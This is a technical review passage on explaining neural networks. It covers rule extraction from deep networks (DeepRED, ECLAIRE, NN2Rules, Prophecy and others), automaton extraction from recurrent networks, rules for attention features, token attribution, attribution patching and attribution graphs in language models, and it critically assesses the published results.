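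Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows no delay for Article 86. However, the postponed provisions include the one that classifies systems as high-risk, which takes effect for credit assessment only on 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems on a list already in the Act.

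Attributions or a checked rule could show the main elements of such a decision, but neither describes the AI system's role in it, because both explain the model's output and not what people did with it. To describe that role, a lender would have to explain whether a loan officer reviewed the score, what else the officer considered, and whether the officer could have overruled it.

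## Can rules be extracted from deep networks?

Thrun doubted in 1995 that arbitrary networks could yield compact and accurate rules. Even for his robot arm, with only five joint angles as inputs, 10,000 rules were not enough to cover every case. Deep networks have several hidden layers and often thousands of inputs, so extracting rules from them should be harder still. For a long time few people tried. Hailesilassie (2016) reviewed 14 extraction algorithms in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* and found only one made for deep networks.

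### How depth multiplies rules

A decompositional method describes each layer in terms of the layer below it, then substitutes one set of rules into the next. Suppose three rules with two conditions each describe the output in terms of the last hidden layer. Suppose also that every condition on a hidden unit takes three rules, again with two conditions each, to express in terms of the layer below. Substituting into a rule with two conditions gives 3 × 3 = 9 new rules with four conditions each, and the next substitution starts from those longer rules:

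| Hidden layers | Rules over the inputs | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,187 | 8 |
| 3 | 14,348,907 | 16 |

An algorithm can delete contradictory rules and repeated conditions, but only after generating many of them. Errors also accumulate. If each of three translations is right for 95% of cases and their mistakes are independent, all three are right for only about 86%.

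Image networks add a different problem, because their inputs are individual pixel values. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A condition such as "pixel 400 is darker than 0.3" means little to a reader, however short the rule is. If the digit moves a few pixels to one side, the condition tests a different part of it.

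### An exact tree that explains little

A decision tree can in principle reproduce a ReLU network with perfect fidelity, because the network is linear for any fixed set of active units. Verifiers use the same fact. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) mentions several methods that build decision trees equivalent to an entire network.

Take a network with inputs x and y and two hidden units, ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 1). Its class is positive if their outputs add up to more than 0.5. Two tests settle which units are on, and a third gives the class:

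| Is x > y? | Is x + y > 1? | Sum of hidden outputs | Positive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2x − 1 | x > 0.75 |
| Yes | No | x − y | x − y > 0.5 |
| No | Yes | x + y − 1 | x + y > 1.5 |
| No | No | 0 | Never |

If the network has a second hidden layer, the tree must also test each unit in that layer. These tests differ from branch to branch because they depend on which units in the first hidden layer are on.

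Fifteen hidden units can have up to 32,768 on/off combinations, and 300 units can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these combinations may be impossible. For example, ten first-layer units with two inputs can produce at most 56 of their 1,024 combinations, because ten straight lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions. But if a layer has at least as many inputs as units, all the combinations can occur.

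Explaining a single decision requires only one path through the tree, but that path can contain a test for every hidden unit, and each test can be a weighted sum of every input, which for a digit image means 784 pixels. The tree has perfect fidelity because it rearranges the network's own arithmetic. This fits Rudin's argument that a perfect explanation of a whole model would equal the model.

### DeepRED: a tree for every layer

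Zilke, in *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DeepRED, the one deep-network method in Hailesilassie's review. It accepts some error in return for simpler tests:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record every unit's output.
2. Use C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the network's class from the last hidden layer.
3. Take each condition in that tree, such as "unit 3 is above 0.5", and grow another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds.
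4. Repeat this down to the inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into each other, starting at the output, and delete contradictions and repetitions after each substitution.

Unlike most methods of the 1990s, DeepRED doesn't require units to be fully on or off, since C4.5 can choose several thresholds for the same unit. It also ignores any unit that no tree uses.

Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks, limiting each run to 10,000 megabytes of memory and 24 hours. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded a limit. Most of these ran out of memory while merging the rules, which is consistent with the growth in the table above. The hardest network distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits, and only four of its 21 runs finished. In another run, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules but ran out of time while checking their fidelity.

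For comparison, Zilke also used C4.5 as a pedagogical method, learning the network's classes directly from the pixels:

| Rules for the digit network | Conditions in total | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRED, short version | 1 | 87% |
| DeepRED, long version | 120,426 | 94% |
| C4.5, short version | 8 | 94% |
| C4.5, long version | 271 | 96% |

About 55% of the test images belonged to the more common class, so even the single condition captured much of the network's behaviour. That condition may test a pixel near the centre, where a zero has its hole. Looking inside the network had no benefit here, since C4.5 matched DeepRED's best fidelity with about one fifteen-thousandth as many conditions.

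DeepRED did much better than C4.5 on parity, where the class is positive if an odd number of eight yes/no inputs are on. C4.5 was trained on up to 150 of the 256 possible inputs and did no better than chance on the rest. Given enough examples, DeepRED extracted rules that classified every test case correctly. It produced 128 rules with eight conditions each, the fewest rules that can solve this problem when conditions are joined only by "and".

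However, Zilke had built the parity network by hand from small modules that each compared two values. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained fully connected networks with the same layout and could not repeat the success. DeepRED can therefore recover a neat structure that a network already has, but ordinary training may not produce one.

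### Retraining the network first

González and colleagues tried to create that structure with two retraining techniques. The first removes connections one at a time, retrains the network after each removal, and restores the connection if accuracy falls by more than 1%. The second adds a penalty that pushes each hidden unit's output towards −1 or 1, the ends of its range, so that a single threshold can describe the unit.

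They tested both on networks with three hidden layers that had learned 20 yes/no functions perfectly. Removing connections made the rules between layers much simpler, but it also spread the units' outputs more evenly over their range. The network had packed more information into fewer units, so a single threshold per unit lost much of it. Adding the penalty prevented this loss, but the network kept more of its connections.

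The benefit of retraining was clearest when the extraction algorithm saw only a quarter of the possible inputs. Rules from the retrained networks were then significantly more accurate on the remaining inputs than rules from C4.5. Without retraining, DeepRED was not significantly better than C4.5. No version did better than chance on parity.

Rules extracted after retraining describe the retrained network rather than the original, an objection that also applies to the pruning methods of the 1990s. This matters little in these experiments because the researchers knew the correct function and both networks computed it almost perfectly.

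### ECLAIRE: one substitution per layer

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, an algorithm designed to limit the growth in rules by treating the hidden layers in parallel instead of chaining them together. For each layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's class from that layer's outputs. It then learns to predict from the network's inputs whether those rules' conditions hold, skipping the layers in between. Finally, it combines the rules from every layer into one set.

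In the earlier example, one substitution turned three rules into 27. If ECLAIRE also produced 27 rules for each hidden layer, three hidden layers would give 3 × 27 = 81 rules instead of over 14 million. The number of rules grows in proportion to the number of layers, and errors build up over fewer steps.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that ECLAIRE was more accurate and more faithful than earlier decompositional methods on six tasks, while producing fewer rules and using orders of magnitude less time and memory. It also beat ordinary rule learning, which suggests that the hidden layers can contain useful information that a rule learner does not extract from the raw inputs.

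ECLAIRE's results may vary with the network, though. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) tested it on data with ten numerical features, where the class is positive if exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1. They quote an accuracy of 91.8% from the original paper, for a network with three hidden layers. In their own test, on networks with 128 hidden units, ECLAIRE's rules were 99.5% accurate on one split of the data and about 65% accurate on another.

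DeepRED's intermediate rules show how one layer builds on the one before. ECLAIRE's shortcut loses this information because its rules relate each layer only to the inputs and the output.

### NN2Rules: exact rules for small networks

Lal and Mithal (2022) designed *NN2Rules* for perfect fidelity rather than short rules. It works with ReLU units and with features that take one of a few values, such as colour. For each hidden unit, it lists rules, each paired with the linear function that the unit computes when the rule applies.

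Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. Let r be 1 if the tomato is red and 0 if it is yellow, and let s be 0 if it is small and 1 if it is medium or big. After simplification, the hidden units are

h₁ = ReLU(3r + s − 3) and h₂ = ReLU(r + s − 1)

and the network predicts "ripe" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. For a red tomato, both units output s, so the sum is 2s. For a yellow one, both output 0. The network therefore predicts "ripe" for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and for no others.

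The next layer's rules come from combining the units' lists of rules. Six units with 100 rules each have 100⁶, or a trillion, possible combinations. NN2Rules reduces this number by listing the features in the same order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, so combining two lists of 100 gives at most 200 rules. However, this ordering can split a single natural rule into several longer ones.

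Lal and Mithal trained networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, on four datasets. They also made a shorter list by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example:

| Dataset | Rules in exact list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
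| Nursery | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The exact lists match the network on every possible input, including those it misclassifies, which none of the approximate methods can guarantee. But a network with nine hidden units needed 12,802 rules on the income data. Listing the 1,793 distinct positive cases in the training data would have been shorter, although that list would not have covered new cases.

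The short rule lists are easier to read but sometimes fail to match the network on inputs it misclassifies, where an explanation is most useful. For the nursery data, dropping 38 rules cut fidelity on these errors from 100% to 53.1%, while a simplified version of TREPAN scored 87.5%.

### From pixels to learned features

None of these methods makes individual pixels meaningful. An alternative is to write rules about the features that the network has learned in a hidden layer.

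Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested how well M-of-N rules can describe each layer using the layer below. Their search balances a rule's error against its complexity. In the final layer, which turns features into classes, rules that used as few as three of 128 units often reached over 99% accuracy. In the internal layers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and they concluded that extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. These results are some of the most direct evidence for Thrun's doubt, and they suggest that the last step of a deep network can be much easier to describe than the steps before it.

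Several methods for image networks concentrate on that last step. A convolutional network's small sets of weights are called filters, and those in later layers can respond to recognisable things, such as wheels. A typical method has four steps:

1. Run many images through the network and record how strongly each filter in a late layer responds.
2. Choose a threshold for each filter, and code its response as on or off.
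3. Learn rules that predict the network's class from the filters that are on.
4. Name each filter after looking at the images to which it responds most strongly.

The result might be "if wheel and window, then car". This is far easier to read than a rule about pixels, but coding each filter as on or off loses information. Suppose the network predicts "car" when 2 × wheel + window is greater than 9, and a filter counts as on above 2.5. An image with wheel 3.2 and window 3.1 scores 9.5, while one with wheel 3.1 and window 2.6 scores 8.8. Both filters are on in both images, but the network predicts "car" only for the first, so no rule based on which filters are on can match the network for both. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, found that the loss was greater when they chained approximations of several layers.

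Naming the filters can introduce mistakes that don't affect a rule's fidelity score. For example, if the "wheel" filter also responds to clock faces, its name will mislead readers of the rule. Another approach is to train small additional networks to recognise chosen concepts from the main network's activations. Trieu and Son point out that this requires labelled examples of each concept, usually from an expert. Neither approach produces rules that explain how the network detects a wheel.

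### Prophecy: rules about hidden units

Prophecy, a tool from Gopinath and colleagues, can extract rules from a network without assigning meanings to its hidden units. It records the units' outputs in a chosen layer and trains a decision tree on them to predict some property of the network's output, such as its class or whether that class is correct. It keeps as rules the tree paths that were always right on the training data, tests them on new data, and can pass them to the verifier Marabou to try to prove them.

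Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated this on a network for handwritten digits with two convolutional layers, followed by layers of 32 and ten units. One rule for the digit 5 covered 78% of the test images of that digit and was always right on the test data. Marabou proved the rule in 15 seconds, for inputs and unit outputs within the ranges seen in the supporting training images. But the rule constrains the layer of ten units, which appear to hold the scores for the ten digits. It requires a high score for 5 and limits the other scores, so it comes close to restating how the network picks a class.

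A rule for the digit 2 used the layer of 32 units and so reached further into the network. It covered only 18% of the test images of that digit. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that the rule excludes six of the nine other digits, but ran out of time on the remaining three.

Prophecy was also applied to CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. The task was to predict whether CLIP had classified a picture of a car or truck correctly, using 263,168 activations from one layer. Prophecy found rules in 81 seconds. On the test images, the rule for correct classifications was right 67.0% of the time. The published precision and recall figures imply that the test set contained 100 correct classifications and 49 errors, so always predicting "correct" would have been right 67.1% of the time.

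The rule had been perfect on the training images, probably by chance. With hundreds of thousands of activations and only about 350 images, some thresholds will separate almost any two groups of images. Prophecy can process a large model quickly, but this test gives no evidence that its rules describe such a model.

### Keeping the rules linked

Trieu and Son's system, xDNN(ASP), builds trees layer by layer, much as DeepRED does, but never merges them. It writes the rules as a logic program that keeps hidden-unit conditions as intermediate steps, so the program's size grows only in proportion to the network's.

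In a small example, a network with two hidden layers learned to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The extracted program predicts "no" if a unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37. That unit is in this range if a unit in the first hidden layer is at most 0.22, which occurs when both inputs are off, or above 0.75, which occurs when both are on. A reader can follow these rules, but Trieu and Son acknowledge that the program becomes hard to inspect when there are many units.

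The main test used the ten-feature data described above and networks with one hidden layer. The best rules were 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network and 84.4% for an ordinary decision tree. In a harder version, the class depended on three features. Rules from a network with 128 hidden units were 83.4% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the network and 52.3% for an ordinary tree, so the rules captured something that the tree missed.

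Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the rules' accuracy with the network's, rather than by counting how often the two agree. In the harder test, the ratio of the two accuracies is about 91%. The rules and the network could agree on anywhere from 75.3% of cases, if they never made the same mistake, to 91.5%, if the rules repeated all of the network's mistakes.

The program also showed that only a few hidden units had much influence, so the researchers trained a new network with ten hidden units instead of 128. The new network's accuracy was 92.1%.

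### Evolving short rules

The NeuroRule of Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) is a pedagogical system, unlike its 1995 namesake. It starts with 100 random rule sets, then changes and recombines them over 200 generations, favouring those that agree most often with the network. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

They tested it on three medical datasets, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Rewarding brevity reduced the average number of conditions from 39–197 to 1.5–14, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A few conditions were apparently enough to classify most of these patients.

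Whether the rules explain the networks is less clear, because the published tables give accuracy and not fidelity, though the accuracy figures put some limits on fidelity. In one breast cancer experiment, the network trained on the 80% of patients whose measurements were closest to the middle of the range. It was right on every test patient from that group, so the rules' accuracy of 94.7% is also their fidelity. Among patients with more extreme measurements, the network was 75.9% accurate and the short rules were 92.5% accurate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of those patients.

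Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a sign that the rules capture more general principles. That may be true, but Zhou's warning about rules that outperform their network applies here too.

The system can also work without the original data, by querying the network on random values within each feature's range. This usually lowered accuracy somewhat, from 90.0% to 83.5% on one heart disease test. The researchers suggest that the network behaves unreliably in regions where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduce this behaviour, much as TREPAN's trees can when queries describe impossible patients.

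### Networks built as formulas

A Łukasiewicz network can itself be read as a rule. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each unit sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. A unit that computes x + y − 1 therefore acts as "and", and one that computes x + y acts as "or". For inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, the "and" is 0.7 and the "or" is 1.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* aims to make such networks deeper by adding each block's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of 1, so it is exactly an "and" if its bias is −1 or an "or" if its bias is 0. This holds at any depth, but the units inside each block still need suitable weights.

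These networks are hard to train. Across six datasets and three training methods, mean accuracy ranged from 47% to 71%. On five of the datasets, one method gave every case the same class, so its accuracy was identical in all ten trials. Only one formula could be read without approximating any unit. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about describing robots, and was equivalent to "neither this body shape nor this jacket colour".

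That formula was 97.2% accurate, although its training method averaged 71.4% on MONK-3. The paper attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data. However, MONK-3's definition has a second clause, under which a robot is also positive if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. Exactly 12 of the 432 test cases are positive only because of this clause. That is 2.8% of the cases, the same as the formula's error rate, so the formula had found most of the true rule but not this clause.

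The paper also presents a formula for heart disease with an accuracy of 85%. This conflicts with its results table, where all ten trials of the same training method have an accuracy of 60%.

### Which networks have these methods handled?

Most of the tests used networks that are small by any modern standard:

| Method | Hidden layers tested | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 10 and 5 units for digits, 40 and 30 for letters, and five small layers for parity | 5 to 784 |
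| DeepRED after retraining | Three layers, with up to 28 units in the first | 6 to 14 |
| ECLAIRE | Three layers in the ten-feature test | 10 |
| NN2Rules | 6 and 3 units | 6 to 9 features |
| Prophecy | A small convolutional network, and one layer of CLIP | Images |
| xDNN(ASP) | One layer of up to 128 units in the main test | 10 |
| NeuroRule (2026) | 32 and 16 units | Medical records |
| Łukasiewicz networks | Small networks, such as one with six first-layer units for heart disease | 17 to 111 |

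DeepRED failed to finish 17 of 21 runs on the digit network, which had about 7,900 weights. This is hard to reconcile with González and colleagues' description of DeepRED as scalable to large architectures. VGG-16, the image classifier from the verification competition, has more than 17,000 times as many weights as the digit network.

For a large network with meaningful inputs, pedagogical methods are more practical. Hailesilassie recommended them for deep networks because extra hidden layers don't make them harder to use. The eight conditions that C4.5 found for the digit network support that advice. For images, rules about the final layer's features are the best-supported option, though they leave most of the network unexplained.

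## Do the older methods apply to transformers and language models?

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, while MLP layers, which are multilayer perceptrons, process each position separately. An attention layer has several heads. At position t, each head computes

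output = Σᵢ aₜᵢ × (value computed from token i)

The sum covers position t and all earlier positions. The attention weights aₜᵢ add up to 1, and each depends on how well a "key" computed at position i matches a "query" computed at position t.

### Too many inputs for rules

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token inputs. A rule that fixes five of the ten tokens covers one input in 3 × 10²³. Even a trillion such rules would cover at most about one input in 300 billion.

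Most of those inputs are gibberish, so a user might only want rules for real text. Even then, adding one word at the start of a sentence shifts every later token, so a rule about the fifth token tests a different word. Learning rules from queries is no easier. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, which for text would produce almost only gibberish.

Rules for text therefore need conditions that can hold at any position. In the 1990s, researchers found one way to write such rules for recurrent networks.

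### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size list of numbers, its state, after each one. A finite automaton also updates a state after each symbol, but it has only finitely many states. Four states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s of any length contains "000". Three record how many 0s have just occurred in a row (none, one or two), and the fourth records that "000" has already appeared.

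In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) describe and test an extraction method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The method divides the range of each number in the network's state into q equal intervals, treats each combination of intervals as one state of the automaton, and follows the network from its starting state to see where each symbol leads. The original networks had eight hidden values, so q = 2 gives at most 256 states. With 50 hidden values, it gives up to 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵. On Weiss and colleagues' own networks, the method did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

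Their alternative uses membership and equivalence queries, as the algorithm for Horn rules does:

1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen sequences and proposes the smallest automaton consistent with the answers.
2. A second, very coarse automaton groups the network's internal states.
3. If the two automata disagree on a sequence, the network settles the matter.
4. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the grouping was wrong, the method splits one group and compares again.

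The method extracted the correct automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each. On randomly generated languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols.

It also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". But the network's behaviour was so irregular that the method never found a good automaton for it. One attempt had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training data.

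Some languages have no finite automaton. Checking that brackets balance, for example, requires counting how many are open, and that count has no upper limit. Weiss and colleagues found that each counterexample let L* handle one more level of nesting. Their automaton for one bracket-matching network handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training data. When they searched for counterexamples at random, the automaton handled two levels and agreed on 87%.

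Automaton extraction fits transformers poorly. A transformer has no fixed-size state to divide up, because attention can use every earlier token. L* also has to test every symbol from every state. The email language had only 38 symbols, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an automaton of 1,000 states would need at least 50 million queries. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that relatively little work has extracted formal rules from ordinary transformers, and they propose a different kind of rule.

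### Rules for attention features

Friedman and colleagues describe individual features rather than a whole model. Sparse autoencoders found these features in the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each feature is a direction in a head's output and is active when the output points far enough in that direction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which is subjective and can mislead.

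The basic rule is a skip-gram, such as "If … then", which matches when "then" occurs anywhere after "If". The method finds these rules from the weights:

1. For each input feature k, compute a value score, which measures how strongly k would activate the output feature if the head attended to it. Keep the 100 highest.
2. For each of these, find the 100 query features q with the highest attention scores, which measure how strongly q makes the head attend to k. This leaves 10,000 pairs out of about 600 million.
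3. Rank the pairs by the product of the two scores, or by a gradient that estimates how much each pair matters on a small set of texts.
4. Write each of the top pairs as a rule, "k … q", and predict that the output feature is active if any rule matches.

For one feature in the first layer, the top pair was "If" (value score 0.139) and "then" (attention score 0.132). This rule alone explained most of the feature's behaviour. Under the 1995 taxonomy, the method is decompositional, but its rules describe learned features instead of hidden units.

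Around 100 skip-grams were enough to describe a majority of features well. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with random texts that didn't activate it, so it included few near misses that a rule might wrongly match. The rules also became less accurate in later layers.

Skip-grams fail when another token draws attention away. One feature was active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows an earlier "://". But if the address contained "twitter", the head attended to it more than to "://" (attention scores of 0.097 and 0.079), and "twitter" had a slightly negative value score. Since attention weights add up to 1, the feature lost most of its support. The full rule is therefore "a web address, unless it contains twitter", which Friedman and colleagues call an absence rule. Someone who read only the top examples would probably miss the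 exception. They found signs of absence rules in over a quarter of first-layer features according to their abstract, or over a third according to their introduction, and in more features at higher layers. In the first layer, each copy of the distracting word added to a text lowered the feature's activation further.

They also found a few counting rules, which are closely related to M-of-N rules. In one, a feature was more active the more often "games" had appeared.

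The input features correspond directly to tokens only in the first layer. Rules for later layers refer to features that need rules of their own, and the method has no rules for the MLP layers in between. It also assumes that one pair of features determines where a head attends, although the attention score adds up contributions from many pairs. The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoders had 2,048 features per head. At 100 rules per feature, a model that is very small by current standards would need about 29 million rules.

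### Scoring the tokens in a prompt

Influence scores need fewer changes. A transformer is differentiable, so gradient × input and integrated gradients can score each of the numbers that represent a token. Adding up those scores gives one score for the token.

Relevance propagation needed new rules for transformers. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) points out that the original version, designed for image models, doesn't apply directly to attention layers, and extends it to a translation transformer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early versions for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks, omitting the MLP blocks. A later version, which *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) adopts, uses one backward pass to compute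 a gradient with modified rules for attention and normalisation, then multiplies it by the input. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that these methods also need to assign relevance to token positions.

Saturation remains a problem. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested attribution methods on recurrent networks with known mechanisms. Saturation affected integrated gradients much less than gradient × input, and it also affected relevance propagation.

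Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which complicates attribution. Suppose 80% of the credit for an answer goes to a reasoning step and 20% to sentence A in the prompt. Of the credit for the reasoning step, 75% goes to sentence B and 25% to A. Scoring only the direct influences on the answer gives A 20% and B nothing. Passing the credit back through the reasoning step gives A another 20%, for a total of 40%, and gives B 60%.

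*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows the credit through the model's reasoning for five attribution methods. It tests the resulting scores on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the original output falls. On two question-answering datasets, these scores did better than direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. Direct scores therefore miss something, but the improved scores may still be far from correct.

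Deletion tests are less informative when the model can answer without the context. For example, deleting the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from a prompt will hardly change the model's answer about the capital. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that such tests are limited because models can generate plausible text from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a second common test, which checks whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different parts of the context. Neither test can give a clear result if removing the context has little effect.

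Long documents create a similar difficulty when they state the same fact several times. Deleting one copy changes the model's output little because the others can substitute for it, as with a, b and c in the saturated classifier.

### Attribution patching

To learn how a language model works, researchers often score its internal components instead of its input. The standard test is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the changed prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the original prompt, and measures how far the output moves back towards "Mary". If it moves far, that activation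 carries information about who should receive the bag.

Each patch requires a separate run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once:

estimated effect = (a_original − a_changed) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation, M is the output measure (the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John"), and the gradient comes from the run on the changed prompt. The formula requires only two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster in the GPT-2 XL example.

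Attribution patching uses the same first-order estimate as the 1995 saliency map of Mørch and colleagues, which multiplied a gradient by the difference between a voxel's value and its average. Attribution patching applies the estimate to an internal activation instead of an input, takes its baseline from a second prompt instead of an average, and measures the effect on a chosen output instead of the training error.

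Attribution patching also has the same weakness. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, so that the weight on one of them is sigmoid(s), where s is the difference between their attention scores. A patch changes s from 5 to −5, and the attention weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007. The gradient at 5 is only 0.0066, so the estimated change is −0.07, but the actual change is −0.99. *AtP* (2024) describes how this saturation makes attribution patching miss important components. Its remedy is to calculate the change in the attention weight exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

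*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a fairly weak correlation between estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27), though the estimates still helped find the relevant parts of a model. Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at one position. He recommends the method for generating hypotheses, which can then be checked with activation patching.

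Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest actual effects, they divided the average error by the range of actual effects. The result varied from 7% to 69%. Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and the curvature of the patched component itself did not predict it.

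Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H contains the second derivatives of M. (The second-order term in the 1995 method was different. It accounted for the curvature of the squared error but still treated the network's output as linear.) In the attention example, the correction moves the estimate from −0.07 to −0.39. Splitting the patch into five equal steps, and correcting each one, gives −0.99.

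Some of the measured errors were:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well on the John and Mary name task in the larger model. A single step overshoots badly in Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large. On factual recall, at least half of the error remains no matter how many steps are used, so ranking components for those tasks still requires patching the top candidates directly.

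Errors can hide an important component. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest actual effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction, relative to the original estimate, as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, this flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were wrong by that much.

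### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching scores components one at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead map how internal features influence each other as the model turns a prompt into an output. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then substitute these features for the MLP layers to get a replacement model.

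For a single prompt, they then build a graph:

1. Run the original model and hold its attention weights and normalisation fixed.
2. Add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Connect tokens, features, error nodes and outputs. The strength of each connection is the activation of the source times the weight to the target.
4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

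The product of activation and weight is Sanger's 1989 contribution score, now computed between learned features across many layers. A feature's incoming contributions add up to its total input. The last step typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

For example, an 18-layer model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths to the output, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and pass through features that promote the first letter of each word.

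With its error nodes, the graph's model always gives the same output as the original model on that prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the error nodes add back everything the transcoders miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph is right.

Running the replacement model without error nodes is a harder test. The best version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure would be higher on easier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but its prompts come from a narrow set of tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

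Two other measures give partial credit when some of the influence comes from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the tokens through features, rather than starting at an error node. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. On one sample prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and completeness of 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

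Larger models are harder to imitate. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Their method lets the number of active features vary between layers, because the middle layers are the hardest to reproduce. It still left 27.1% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer had the same number of active features and 32.2% for the earlier standard method.

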